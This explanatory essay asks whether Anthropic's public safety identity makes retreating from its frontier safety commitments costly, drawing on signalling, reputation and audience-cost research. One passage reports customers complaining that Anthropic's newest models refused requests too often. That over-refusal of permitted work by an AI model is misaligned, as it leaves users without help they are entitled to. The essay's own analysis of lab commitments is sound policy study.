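# Can a public safety identity make it costlier for an AI lab to retreat from its commitments?

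## What a safety identity is and what retreat means

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Stelling, Murray and colleagues named five in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. All five have published policies on the catastrophes their models might help cause, such as a biological weapon attack.

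A company has a safety identity when it consistently presents itself to the public as putting safety first, in its mission, policies, hiring and marketing. Labs with such an identity also make promises about safety, which can become harder to keep when a rival releases a stronger model, customers complain, or a government wants something the promise forbids. The identity may then keep the lab from breaking its promise, or the lab may be able to drop the promise without losing anything.

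Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an unusually full identity of this kind. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) recounts how Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI to found the company, partly because they thought OpenAI put commercial products ahead of safety. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the company has published policies. The identity also helps Anthropic sell its product and recruit. Amodei told Kahn, "Businesses value trust and reliability." The State of AI, an online publication, describes an employee named Coxon who joined in 2026 because of the company's safety reputation and later resigned.

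### Commitments and the documents that hold them

A commitment is a public statement that a company will or will not do something in stated circumstances. The usual form in AI is the if-then commitment. As described in a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, this means that if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further development until protections Y are in place. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company could release it only after making sure that consumers had no easy way to get that help from it.

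Labs publish these commitments in a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

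It is often unclear how much the frameworks commit companies to. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Vague wording is part of the problem. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and they often leave unclear who has the final say. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the frameworks as setting out measures that developers "intend to implement", which is weaker than a promise. AI Lab Watch, which tracks labs' commitments, asks labs to keep explanations of their plans separate from binding commitments. Judging whether a company has retreated requires knowing which of the two it had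 offered.

Some commitments depend on what rivals do. For measures that would burden a lab and be ineffective if it acted alone, AI Lab Watch recommends that the lab promise to act if it is assured that all the others will too. Anthropic seems to take this approach to slowing development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's first public share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not pace its work on its own and wants most such measures to apply across the industry. A company can keep a promise like that without ever slowing down, because the condition may never be met.

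### Three forms of retreat

Retreat means weakening a commitment. A company can revise the text openly, read the old text in a new way, or quietly fail to do what the text requires. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the RSP, and its history supplies an example of each:

- **Open revision.** In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed its undertaking to pause unilaterally if required safeguards were not ready.
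- **Reinterpretation.** It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing models' autonomy without amending the policy, and later conceded that an ambiguity in the old wording "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update".
- **Quiet non-performance.** It finished one round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval had run out, and disclosed this later, in October 2024.

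The lapse over the autonomy tasks and the three-day delay in testing were small, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. But they show how one form of retreat can lead to another. After missing the three-month testing interval, the company extended it to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse.

Non-performance, which a company need not announce, can also be larger and last longer. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still included no framework from six of the twenty, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

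A lab can revise its commitments without retreating from them. In April 2026 Anthropic tightened its policy by giving its independent trustees the power to request outside review of its risk reports. A workable test for retreat is whether the new text permits something the old text forbade, though outsiders can find even that hard to interpret. In February 2025 xAI's framework promised that external teams would test its safeguards. By August xAI had removed the promise and said only that it "may" show vetted outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues point out that, without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a company that has learned something from one that has lowered its standards. They add that the public text may change while internal practice stays the same or improves. Practice also sometimes falls short of the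 text. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) stressed a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices.

### Who can punish a retreat

A reputation can make retreat costly only if somebody would withhold something in response.

Customers can refuse to buy. Some of Anthropic's customers do seem to have chosen it for safety. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that clients in finance and health care pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. But these buyers want a model that resists manipulation and keeps company secrets, which is different from a promise to halt development of a dangerous model. A bank might never notice if Anthropic dropped that promise. Kahn also attributes much of Claude's success to its performance, especially at coding.

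Staff can leave, and potential recruits can choose not to apply. Coxon told a newspaper that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Investors can refuse to invest or pay less for shares, although it is not obvious that a retreat on safety would lead them to do so. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company when writing for investors and played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

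Governments can withhold contracts and permissions or impose fines. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Other labs can respond to a retreat by relaxing their own restraint. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Everyone, including the lab that moved first, then loses whatever protection the other labs' caution had provided.

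The safety research community, meaning the academics, evaluators and advocacy groups who study these risks, can withhold endorsement, cooperation and good grades. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which concluded that the industry's frameworks "have weak teeth". Anthropic ranked first with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A lab can keep its rank if its rivals retreat too, which limits how much rankings can deter retreat.

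Any of these audiences can also press a lab to retreat. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on its newest models because customers complained about how often the models refused requests. The US government punished the company for holding to its limits on military use. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors this dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The cost of a retreat is therefore what disappointed audiences would withhold, minus what pleased ones would add.

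### What an identity reveals and what it changes

People who ask whether a safety identity is "real" often confuse two questions. The first is whether outsiders can infer the company's character from the identity, and so what it would do if nobody could punish it. The second is whether having the identity changes what the company will later have an incentive to do.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and offered Dario Amodei the job or a merger with Anthropic. He declined both. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, reads the refusal as the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made to signal his credibility. That may be right, though a founder can prefer his own company for reasons unrelated to safety. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, is much more critical. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core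 safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes a "veneer of safety" that the company had used to market itself. Dubach and Khlaaf disagree about Anthropic's character, but neither view settles what the company would lose by breaking a promise now. Amodei gave up the OpenAI job in 2023, whether or not Anthropic keeps the RSP intact.

Whether managers sincerely care about safety does not determine whether they keep their promises. Managers who care only about profit will keep a promise if enough engineers would resign over breaking it, while managers who sincerely care about safety may break one if they come to believe that keeping it would give the lead to a less careful rival.

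A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes or prevents a later change of course. It works through incentives, whatever the company's character. Some are legal. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how Anthropic wanted a "legal architecture" that could commit it to safety while letting it earn profits for investors. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit, and gave a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company the power to elect some of its directors.

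An identity is a looser device, if it is one at all. It can bind a company only if the company has come to depend on it, for example to attract buyers and recruits who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Talk alone does not create that dependence. The State of AI argues that Anthropic gave up little by discussing existential risk for five years, and benefited commercially because doing so set it apart from rivals. The same warnings in a share prospectus carry legal liability. A company's incentives depend on the consequences of going back on its words, which can differ greatly between a blog post and a securities filing.

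### Costlier and too costly

Suppose that retreating from a promise would bring a company a gain *g*, such as earlier sales of a new model. Retreat would also cost it *c* even if it had no reputation for safety: some staff time, some legal work, a few bad headlines. The identity adds a further loss *s*, which the company suffers only if its audiences notice, and they notice with probability *p*. A company that weighs only these sums will retreat when

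*g* > *c* + *p* × *s*.

An identity makes retreat costlier whenever *p* × *s* is above zero, but it prevents retreat only if it raises the whole right-hand side to at least *g*. In an invented example, delaying a release would forgo $2 billion, breaking the promise would ordinarily cost $100 million, and the identity would be certain to add a loss of $500 million in customers and staff. The identity raises the cost of retreat from $100 million to $600 million, but the company still retreats because doing so leaves it $1.4 billion better off.

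The shortfall is likely to be largest when the commitments matter most. An if-then commitment takes effect when a model has become unusually capable. The model is then also most valuable commercially, and a competitor may be close behind. So *g* rises, but *s* may not rise with it.

The form of retreat affects *p*. People will almost certainly notice an open revision, but reinterpretation and quiet non-performance are harder to spot, especially when the commitment is vaguely worded. A strong identity might therefore push a company towards less visible retreats without much changing how much it retreats overall.

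An identity can still change the decision in close cases, where *g* exceeds *c* by only a little. It can also delay a retreat, shrink it, or lead the company to explain the retreat and offer something in exchange. Anthropic published its reasons when it rewrote the RSP, and the new version required regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable justification for xAI's changes. The contrast fits the idea that a company with more reputation at stake does more to explain and offset its retreats, but the two companies differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

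Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the inequality. Theory can give the conditions under which *s* would be large enough to hold a company to its commitments, but not the actual size of *s*. Experiments can show whether people think worse of someone who breaks a promise, though people who disapprove in a survey may not go on to cancel a contract. Statistical studies of companies that dropped public pledges come closer to a money value for *s*, but those companies are in industries unlike AI. Case histories show what happened to mission-led companies when *g* became large, but each case has many causes that are hard to separate. The law can fix some penalties in advance, so that they don't depend on whether customers or staff are disappointed. The record of the AI labs is the only direct evidence, but it covers a handful of companies over a few years, and nobody can observe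 what Anthropic would have done without its safety identity.

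## What signalling and reputation theory predict

Economists and scholars of international relations have long studied when promises are credible. Martin (2010) recounts in *International Institutions* that scholars of international politics often confused what a commitment reveals about the speaker's intentions with how it changes the speaker's incentives, until the political scientist James Fearon separated the two in 1997.

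### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or contradict without penalty. It can still carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, the receiver responds with an action, and that action affects how well each of them does. In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth falls in.

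Suppose a lab's carefulness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants its trust in the lab to equal that number, while the lab wants 0.1 more. If the public believed precise claims, every lab would exaggerate, so the public can't believe them. But it can believe two rough claims. Labs below 0.3 admit that they are not especially careful, and the public gives them trust of 0.15, the average for their group. Labs above 0.3 call themselves careful and get 0.65, the average for theirs. A lab at exactly 0.3 wants trust of 0.4, which is midway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either claim. Every other lab gets closer to the trust it wants by making its own group's claim.

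The more a lab wants to exaggerate, the fewer distinct claims it can credibly make. If the lab in this example wants *b* more trust than it deserves, *N* different claims can be credible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. At *b* = 0.1 that allows two claims. Once *b* reaches 0.25 it allows only one, so people learn nothing from what the lab says. A lab may therefore use vague safety language without trying to be evasive, because with a moderate incentive to exaggerate, it may be unable to say anything more precise and be believed unless it offers evidence.

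According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver might as well ignore the message. This suggests that customers and regulators have little reason to believe a lab's assurances, because nearly every lab wants them to think it is safe, whether or not it is. Recruits may be different, because a reckless lab might not want researchers who will object to its releases, while a careful lab does. Safety talk could then help recruits find the right employer, even though a lab gives up nothing by talking. But a reckless lab that was short of researchers would probably say the same things to attract them.

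Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this kind of reasoning to the ways AI developers present themselves as good for society. She argues that explicit statements of ethical commitment can signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them also reliably behave better. One of her tests is "fakeability", or how easily a company can send the signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A mission statement is very easy to fake, while an independent audit is harder, provided that the auditor chooses what to look at. Rosenstock also points out that companies don't choose which of their actions other people treat as signals, so the public may learn more from a hurried product launch than from the safety page on the same company's website.

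### Costs that reveal and costs that bind

A careful lab can try to distinguish itself by doing something that a careless lab would not copy. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using the job market. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find schooling easier, so a degree can identify them even if it taught them nothing useful. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) quotes Spence's later definition of such a signal as a seller's activity whose cost "varies with product quality".

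An act separates careful labs from reckless ones only if it costs careful labs less than a reputation for safety is worth and costs reckless labs more. Suppose that this reputation is worth $200 million to any lab, and that passing a demanding audit would cost a careful lab $50 million and a reckless lab $300 million, because the reckless lab would have to repair its practices first. Only the careful lab would take the audit, so the public could identify it. If both labs could pass for $50 million, both would spend the money, and the public would learn nothing about which one was careful.

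A successful safety identity can therefore become less informative. If the reputation becomes worth $400 million, the reckless lab will pay for the audit too, and the public can no longer tell from the audit which lab cares about safety for its own sake. The public may not mind, though, because the reckless lab has had to fix its practices.

Spence's signal reveals something about the sender but does not restrict what the sender does next. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on American security commitments, traces the idea of deliberately restricting oneself to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make commitments more credible by tying their own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways for a leader to convince a rival state. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is an expense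 whatever happens. Or a leader can tie hands by making a public threat, which brings a penalty only if the leader later backs down in front of an audience at home. The penalty that audience imposes is called an audience cost.

Anthropic's founders incurred a sunk cost when they gave up their positions at OpenAI, but that sacrifice gives them no reason to keep any particular promise now. By contrast, publishing a clear commitment to pause training requires almost no sacrifice at the time, but binds the company to the extent that people would punish a retreat. The commitment is also informative, because a lab that expected to break it would have been wiser not to make it.

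Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. For an AI lab, the equivalent risk is having to halt a project while a less careful rival continues.

If AI labs behaved like Fearon's leaders, they would rarely retreat, because labs that expected to retreat would not have promised. A lab that does retreat must either have expected a small penalty, in which case its promise was close to cheap talk, or have met circumstances it did not foresee, in which case the promise may have been sincere. Fearon found it puzzling that the logic that prevents bluffing in his model does not seem to operate in every real crisis. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether audiences punish leaders as he assumed.

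Quek noticed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the signaller bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the signaller does later. Separating these differences gives four types of signal. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied them to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the source of the examples below.

| Type of cost | When the signaller pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI |
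|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Investing heavily in facilities for testing models |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the signaller can recover some of it by following through | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |
| Instalment | Later | No | Verifying AI systems on a continuing basis |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the signaller pays only for backing down | Committing publicly to test models |

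CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender will be penalized if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well, but a sender incurs sunk and instalment costs even if it keeps its word. The difference matters for a safety identity because a lab can do many expensive things for safety without increasing the penalty for a future retreat.

Another difficulty with instalments is that a lab can stop paying them. Quek notes that when this is possible, a signaller may need to tie its hands as well. For example, a lab that promises to fund a safety team for five years has to give people some reason to think it will still be funding the team in the fourth year.

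Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each type of signal. For sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, a low cost added no credibility over a signal that cost nothing, while a high cost added a lot. Only reducible costs added credibility even when they were low. The experiments concerned conflicts between states, so the results may not carry over to companies. If they do, a lab's promise gains hardly any credibility from the risk of mild embarrassment if the lab breaks it.

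### The Claude that Anthropic held back

One of CSET's three case studies concerns companies that release large language models. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but waited to release it until another company had put out a similarly capable product. CSET's researchers saw the delay as an instalment cost. In their view, Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by forgoing revenue that it could not later recover, and showed that it did not want to join a hurried race. OpenAI had published a "system card" describing the risks of GPT-4, but the researchers thought its other actions had drowned out that message. One of them, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison later became part of a dispute there.

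A reckless company would have lost the same sales by delaying its launch, so the cost did not differ between careful and reckless labs in the way Spence's model requires. But the two kinds of lab could have placed different values on what they got in return. In 2022 few customers were choosing a chatbot for its maker's caution, so a purely commercial company would have had little reason to give up revenue for a reputation for caution. That makes the delay fairly good evidence of sincerity, if Anthropic could have launched a popular product at the time. A young company might also have waited because it lacked the computing capacity or staff to serve millions of users.

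Observers have speculated that word of the unreleased model reached OpenAI and encouraged it to hurry. If so, the delay did less to slow the race than Anthropic hoped. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that signals can be noisy and that companies may think about their costs differently from governments.

Even on the most favourable reading, the delay in releasing Claude is evidence of how Anthropic behaved when it was ahead and nobody had yet released a comparable chatbot. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if it were behind. The delay also imposed no new costs once Claude was on the market, so if it constrains Anthropic today, it does so through the reputation it helped to build.

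### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what could hold a company to a promise that no court will enforce. The managers in their model care only about wealth. Buyers can't judge a product's quality before they pay, but they find out afterwards and tell one another at no cost. A company that sells poor goods at the price of good ones makes an extra profit for one period, but buyers never trust its claims of quality again.

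Klein and Leffler showed that even such well-informed buyers are not enough to keep companies honest. If competition has pushed the price of good products down to what they cost to make, future sales bring no profit, so a company that cheats loses nothing when buyers leave. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality. Companies stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the present value of their continuing profit exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler describe this premium over cost as "protection money" that buyers pay. At an interest rate of 5% per period, it keeps a company honest as long as one period of cheating would bring in less than 21 times the profit of an honest period.

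Such profits attract new competitors, who can't undercut the price without losing buyers' trust. They compete instead by spending on things that would be worthless without their reputation, such as a logo, an elaborate shopfront or an advertising campaign. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral, which the company forfeits if it cheats. Buyers who see heavy spending can infer that the company would lose a lot by cheating.

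For an AI lab, the model implies that a safety identity holds the lab to its commitments only if it earns a safety premium, meaning extra sales, cheaper funding or better staff that the lab would lose by retreating. Most of what a frontier lab owns would keep its value after a retreat. If Anthropic broke a safety promise, its data centres would run as fast as before and Claude would write the same code, so only the business that depends on its reputation for care would be at risk.

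One weakness of the analogy is that Klein and Leffler's buyers discover a product's quality by using it. A software company that relies on Claude will notice quickly if the code gets worse, but it could use the model for years without learning whether Anthropic had tested it properly for help with biological weapons. Someone else has to find out and tell customers. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that AI systems have so many uses that outsiders struggle to establish that one is safe, and that the evidence they need may expose trade secrets or weaken security. He notes that verification can be difficult even for a simpler product, as Volkswagen's emissions scandal showed. He recommends neutral auditors who can vouch for a claim without publishing all the evidence, and rewards for whistleblowers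 who reveal false claims.

Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know which company let them down. When buyers can't tell, the whole industry's reputation suffers, and each company has less reason to keep its promises. Something similar could happen if people responded to one lab's broken promise by trusting all AI labs a little less.

### The condition for keeping a promise

Klein and Leffler's reasoning leads to a formula for the largest temptation at which a lab would still keep its promise. Let *p* be the safety premium, in profit per quarter (the earlier inequality used *p* for the chance of notice). Let *λ* be the share of the premium that the lab loses if its audiences notice a retreat and blame the lab for it, and let *q* be the chance that they do both. The discount factor *δ* is what a dollar of profit next quarter is worth to the lab today, and *g* is the gain from retreating,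 minus the ordinary costs that any company would face.

A lab that retreats collects *g* now. From the next quarter onwards, with probability *q*, it loses *λp* every quarter. The lab values the first of those losses at *δλp*, the next at *δ*²*λp*, and so on. Since *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + … adds up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*), a lab that weighs only money keeps its promise when

*q* × *λ* × *p* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *g*.

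Setting *q* and *λ* to 1 gives Klein and Leffler's case, in which everyone hears about the cheating and the company loses the whole premium.

The figures in the next table are hypothetical and assume a premium of $100 million a quarter. At a *δ* of 0.95, roughly equivalent to an interest rate of 5% a quarter, the whole future premium is worth 19 quarters of the premium, or $1.9 billion. At a *δ* of 0.8, it is worth only four quarters, or $400 million.

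| Promise | *q* | *λ* | Largest gain it withstands at *δ* = 0.95 | Largest gain it withstands at *δ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.5 | 0.2 | $190 million | $40 million |
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.6 | $1,026 million | $216 million |

*δ* reflects both how patient managers are and how likely the premium is to still exist next quarter. A lab that sees a one-in-five chance each quarter of a rival making its reputation irrelevant should use a *δ* of about 0.8, even if it is otherwise perfectly patient. Fear of falling behind can therefore reduce the temptation a clear promise can withstand by almost four-fifths, even if customers are no more forgiving of a broken promise than before.

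The gain from avoiding a pause could be much larger than any of these figures. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. A pause on new models would put only part of that revenue at risk, because Anthropic could still sell its existing models. If a three-month pause had kept revenue at its second-quarter level, Anthropic would have lost $5.4 billion in sales.

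How much profit it would have lost depends on how much spending it could have cut. If the company could have cut spending in step with sales, it would have lost about $810 million, given its adjusted operating margin of 15%. A patient lab would still keep the clear promise in the table at that loss. But a lab can't easily cut spending during a pause. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing capacity and infrastructure. If it could have cut nothing, the pause would have cost the full $5.4 billion, more than five times the largest loss at which a patient lab would keep the clear promise. A longer pause, or one that let a rival take customers for good, would cost more.

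However, a premium of $100 million is small for Anthropic, at about 0.6% of quarterly revenue. For a lab to keep a clear promise when it could gain $5.4 billion by breaking it, the formula requires a premium of about $530 million a quarter at a *δ* of 0.95. That is 3% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and about a fifth of its adjusted operating profit. A reputation for safety could conceivably be worth that much, given how many of the company's customers are businesses that care about reliability. With a *δ* of 0.8, the required premium rises to $2.5 billion, nearly all of the adjusted operating profit. If the promise is vague, even a patient lab would need a premium of about $2.8 billion.

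Sales growth helps to some extent. Klein and Leffler observe that if buyers expect a company's sales to grow, a smaller premium is enough to keep it honest, since it has more future business to lose. If the $100 million premium grew by 3% a quarter, the clear promise would hold up to a *g* of about $2.5 billion at a *δ* of 0.95, compared with just over $1 billion without growth. But a fast-growing market also makes each month's delay more expensive, so *g* is likely to rise too.

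### Vagueness, escape clauses and the end of the race

Vagueness weakens a promise in two ways. Outsiders are less likely to agree that the lab has retreated, which lowers *q*, and those who do notice have less reason to complain, which lowers *λ*. Because the formula multiplies the two, small reductions in each combine into a large one. Better monitoring alone would not fix this, because it raises only *q*. At a *δ* of 0.95, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 for the vague promise while *λ* stays at 0.2 increases the gain the promise can withstand from $190 million to $342 million. Even if auditors report exactly what a lab did, people may not object much if it promised only to act "as appropriate".

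In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers would refuse to pay a premium for a vague promise, because they work out in advance whether the company will have a reason to cheat. If a lab does earn a premium on such a promise, its customers may not have read it closely, or they may mainly want a secure model, as Salesforce's clients did. Even a large premium for security can leave the lab with little reason to keep a promise about pausing.

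An escape clause, which lets a lab relax a commitment in stated circumstances, has more complicated effects. Consider a promise to pause unless a rival is close to releasing an equally dangerous model. If a rival is close, the lab can continue without breaking its word, so it has little blame to fear. Otherwise it must pause, but it loses less by pausing because customers have nowhere better to go. The clause removes the cases in which *g* is largest and leaves a narrower promise that the lab is more likely to keep. This can be more honest than an unconditional promise that the lab would break under pressure. But the promise doesn't protect the public during a close race, when labs are most tempted to cut corners. And if the lab itself decides whether the condition is met, as with the clause about rivals in earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has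 kept even the narrower promise.

In Klein and Leffler's model, the threat of losing future sales can't stop a company from cheating if everyone knows when it will stop trading. In its last period the company has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Buyers foresee this and won't pay for quality in that period, so the company has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If the end date is uncertain, the threat can still deter cheating.

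A frontier lab is unlikely to have a closing date, but it might expect its safety reputation to stop mattering. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus puts "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, at the centre of its business plan and says that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. If a lab thought that this contest would settle everything within a year, only four quarters of premium would be at stake. The clear promise would then withstand only about $190 million at a *δ* of 0.95, which is no more than the vague promise withstands when the future is open-ended. A lab that believed AI would soon transform the world could, for that reason, care sincerely about safety and yet have very little commercial incentive to protect its reputation for it. The incentive would be stronger if the lab expected people to still need to trust it after the contest.

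### When other labs are racing too

The formula leaves out rivals, which affect every term. If they have all abandoned similar promises, disappointed customers have nowhere better to go, and *λ* falls. The lab can also say that it had no choice, which makes blame less likely. But the last lab with a strong promise is the only supplier for buyers who want one, so its premium may rise. A lab in that position has good reason to stay safer than its rivals, but less reason to stay as safe as it originally promised.

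*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers for a large prize. At each step, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. Skipping them risks a disaster that destroys that developer's winnings. The paper then calculates which strategies would become common in a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best.

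If skipping precautions makes a developer *s* times as fast, two developers are both better off if both are safe whenever the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But safe behaviour spreads by itself only when that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). For a 50% gain in speed, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe behaviour spreads even though both developers would be better off if both were safe. According to Han and colleagues, when there are more than two developers, safe behaviour doesn't spread by itself at any probability of disaster.

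In the next version of the model, developers could promise each other to take safety precautions. The promise took effect only if both agreed, and anyone who made it and then skipped precautions could be slowed down as a punishment. Developers who refused to promise faced no penalty. The arrangement worked well when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher only a little. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most common strategy was then to make the promise, keep it and punish anyone who broke it. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers survived by promising safety and then ignoring it. Results were similar when an outside institution punished cheats instead of the other developer.

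Han and colleagues also examined a system without voluntary promises, in which any developer who skipped precautions could be punished. When punishment was effective and easy to impose, it discouraged risk-taking even where the danger was low and everyone would have gained from moving faster. When punishment was inefficient, skipping precautions remained common in much of the dilemma range. Voluntary promises did better in both situations, but only because someone enforced them. A safety identity with no penalty for retreat would leave room for cheats like those in this model, who benefit from other developers' trust.

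Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a developer's public reputation could serve as the penalty, but the punishment they modelled reduces a cheating developer's speed and so its chance of winning. Losing its best researchers would slow a lab much more than losing a few cautious customers, which is a reason to think that staff can enforce a promise more effectively than customers can. The model also understates the potential harm, because its disasters ruin only the developer who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could also harm rivals and the public. Counting that harm would widen the range of conditions in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful.

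LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, studied a related problem, the many AI ethics guidelines that nobody enforces. In their model, each member of a group can give up a fraction *c* of its resources to follow a shared norm. If too few do so, there is a probability *r* that everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of what they have. A member does better by leaving the effort to others unless its own contribution brings the group up to the number needed and *r* × *m* is greater than *c*. From simulations with groups of up to 20, LaCroix and Mohseni concluded that cooperation should be easiest when groups are small, following the norm takes few resources, and members think failure would be dangerous.

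LaCroix and Mohseni model individual researchers, but the reasoning extends to labs. The small number of frontier labs should make cooperation easier, and the cost of a long pause should make it harder. The model also leaves out retreat, because anyone in it who says they will cooperate does so.

A safety identity might reduce corner-cutting even if it does not bind the lab that has it. Brundage argues that developers cut corners partly because they fear that others are doing so, and that they would find it easier to be careful if they could see that their rivals were. A lab that made its precautions visible would then reduce the pressure on other labs, and in turn on itself. The main obstacle, which Rosenstock identifies, is that labs can signal good intentions without changing their behaviour much, while a lab that sacrifices a lot to signal them may be unable to keep up with its competitors.

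## Experiments on how people judge broken promises

Fearon's theory assumes that the public punishes leaders who make a threat and then back down. Historical cases are a poor test of this because leaders tend to avoid threats that the public would punish them for breaking. Nomikos (2019) explains in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* that researchers instead write a story about a crisis and randomly assign each participant to read that the leader either backed down from a threat or stayed out from the start. They measure the audience cost as the difference in approval between the two versions.

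### Presidents who go back on their word

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments embedded in public opinion surveys. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that approval of an American president was 16 percentage points lower if the president threatened to use force against an invading country and then did nothing than if the president stayed out. When Tomz asked participants why they disapproved, 72% cited the president's inconsistency.

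Levy and colleagues tested whether people also punish a leader who promises not to act and then acts. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 people online and randomly assigned them to six groups of about 370. Everyone read that a country had invaded its neighbour and that the attack was continuing. The groups differed in what the president had said, what the president then did, and whether new information had prompted a change of course.

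| What the president said | What the president did | New information? | Participants who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
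| The US will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | No | 53% |

The fairest comparisons are between presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Approval of presidents who stayed out was 22 points lower if they had threatened to send troops. Approval of presidents who sent troops without citing new information was 12 points lower if they had promised to stay out.

Part of the 22-point penalty may be a reaction to the policy or the threat itself rather than to inconsistency. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, asked whether audiences care more about consistency between words and deeds or about the policy itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that people may punish a president for threatening force in the first place, and call this a belligerence cost. They designed an experiment to separate this cost from the punishment for inconsistency,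 and concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

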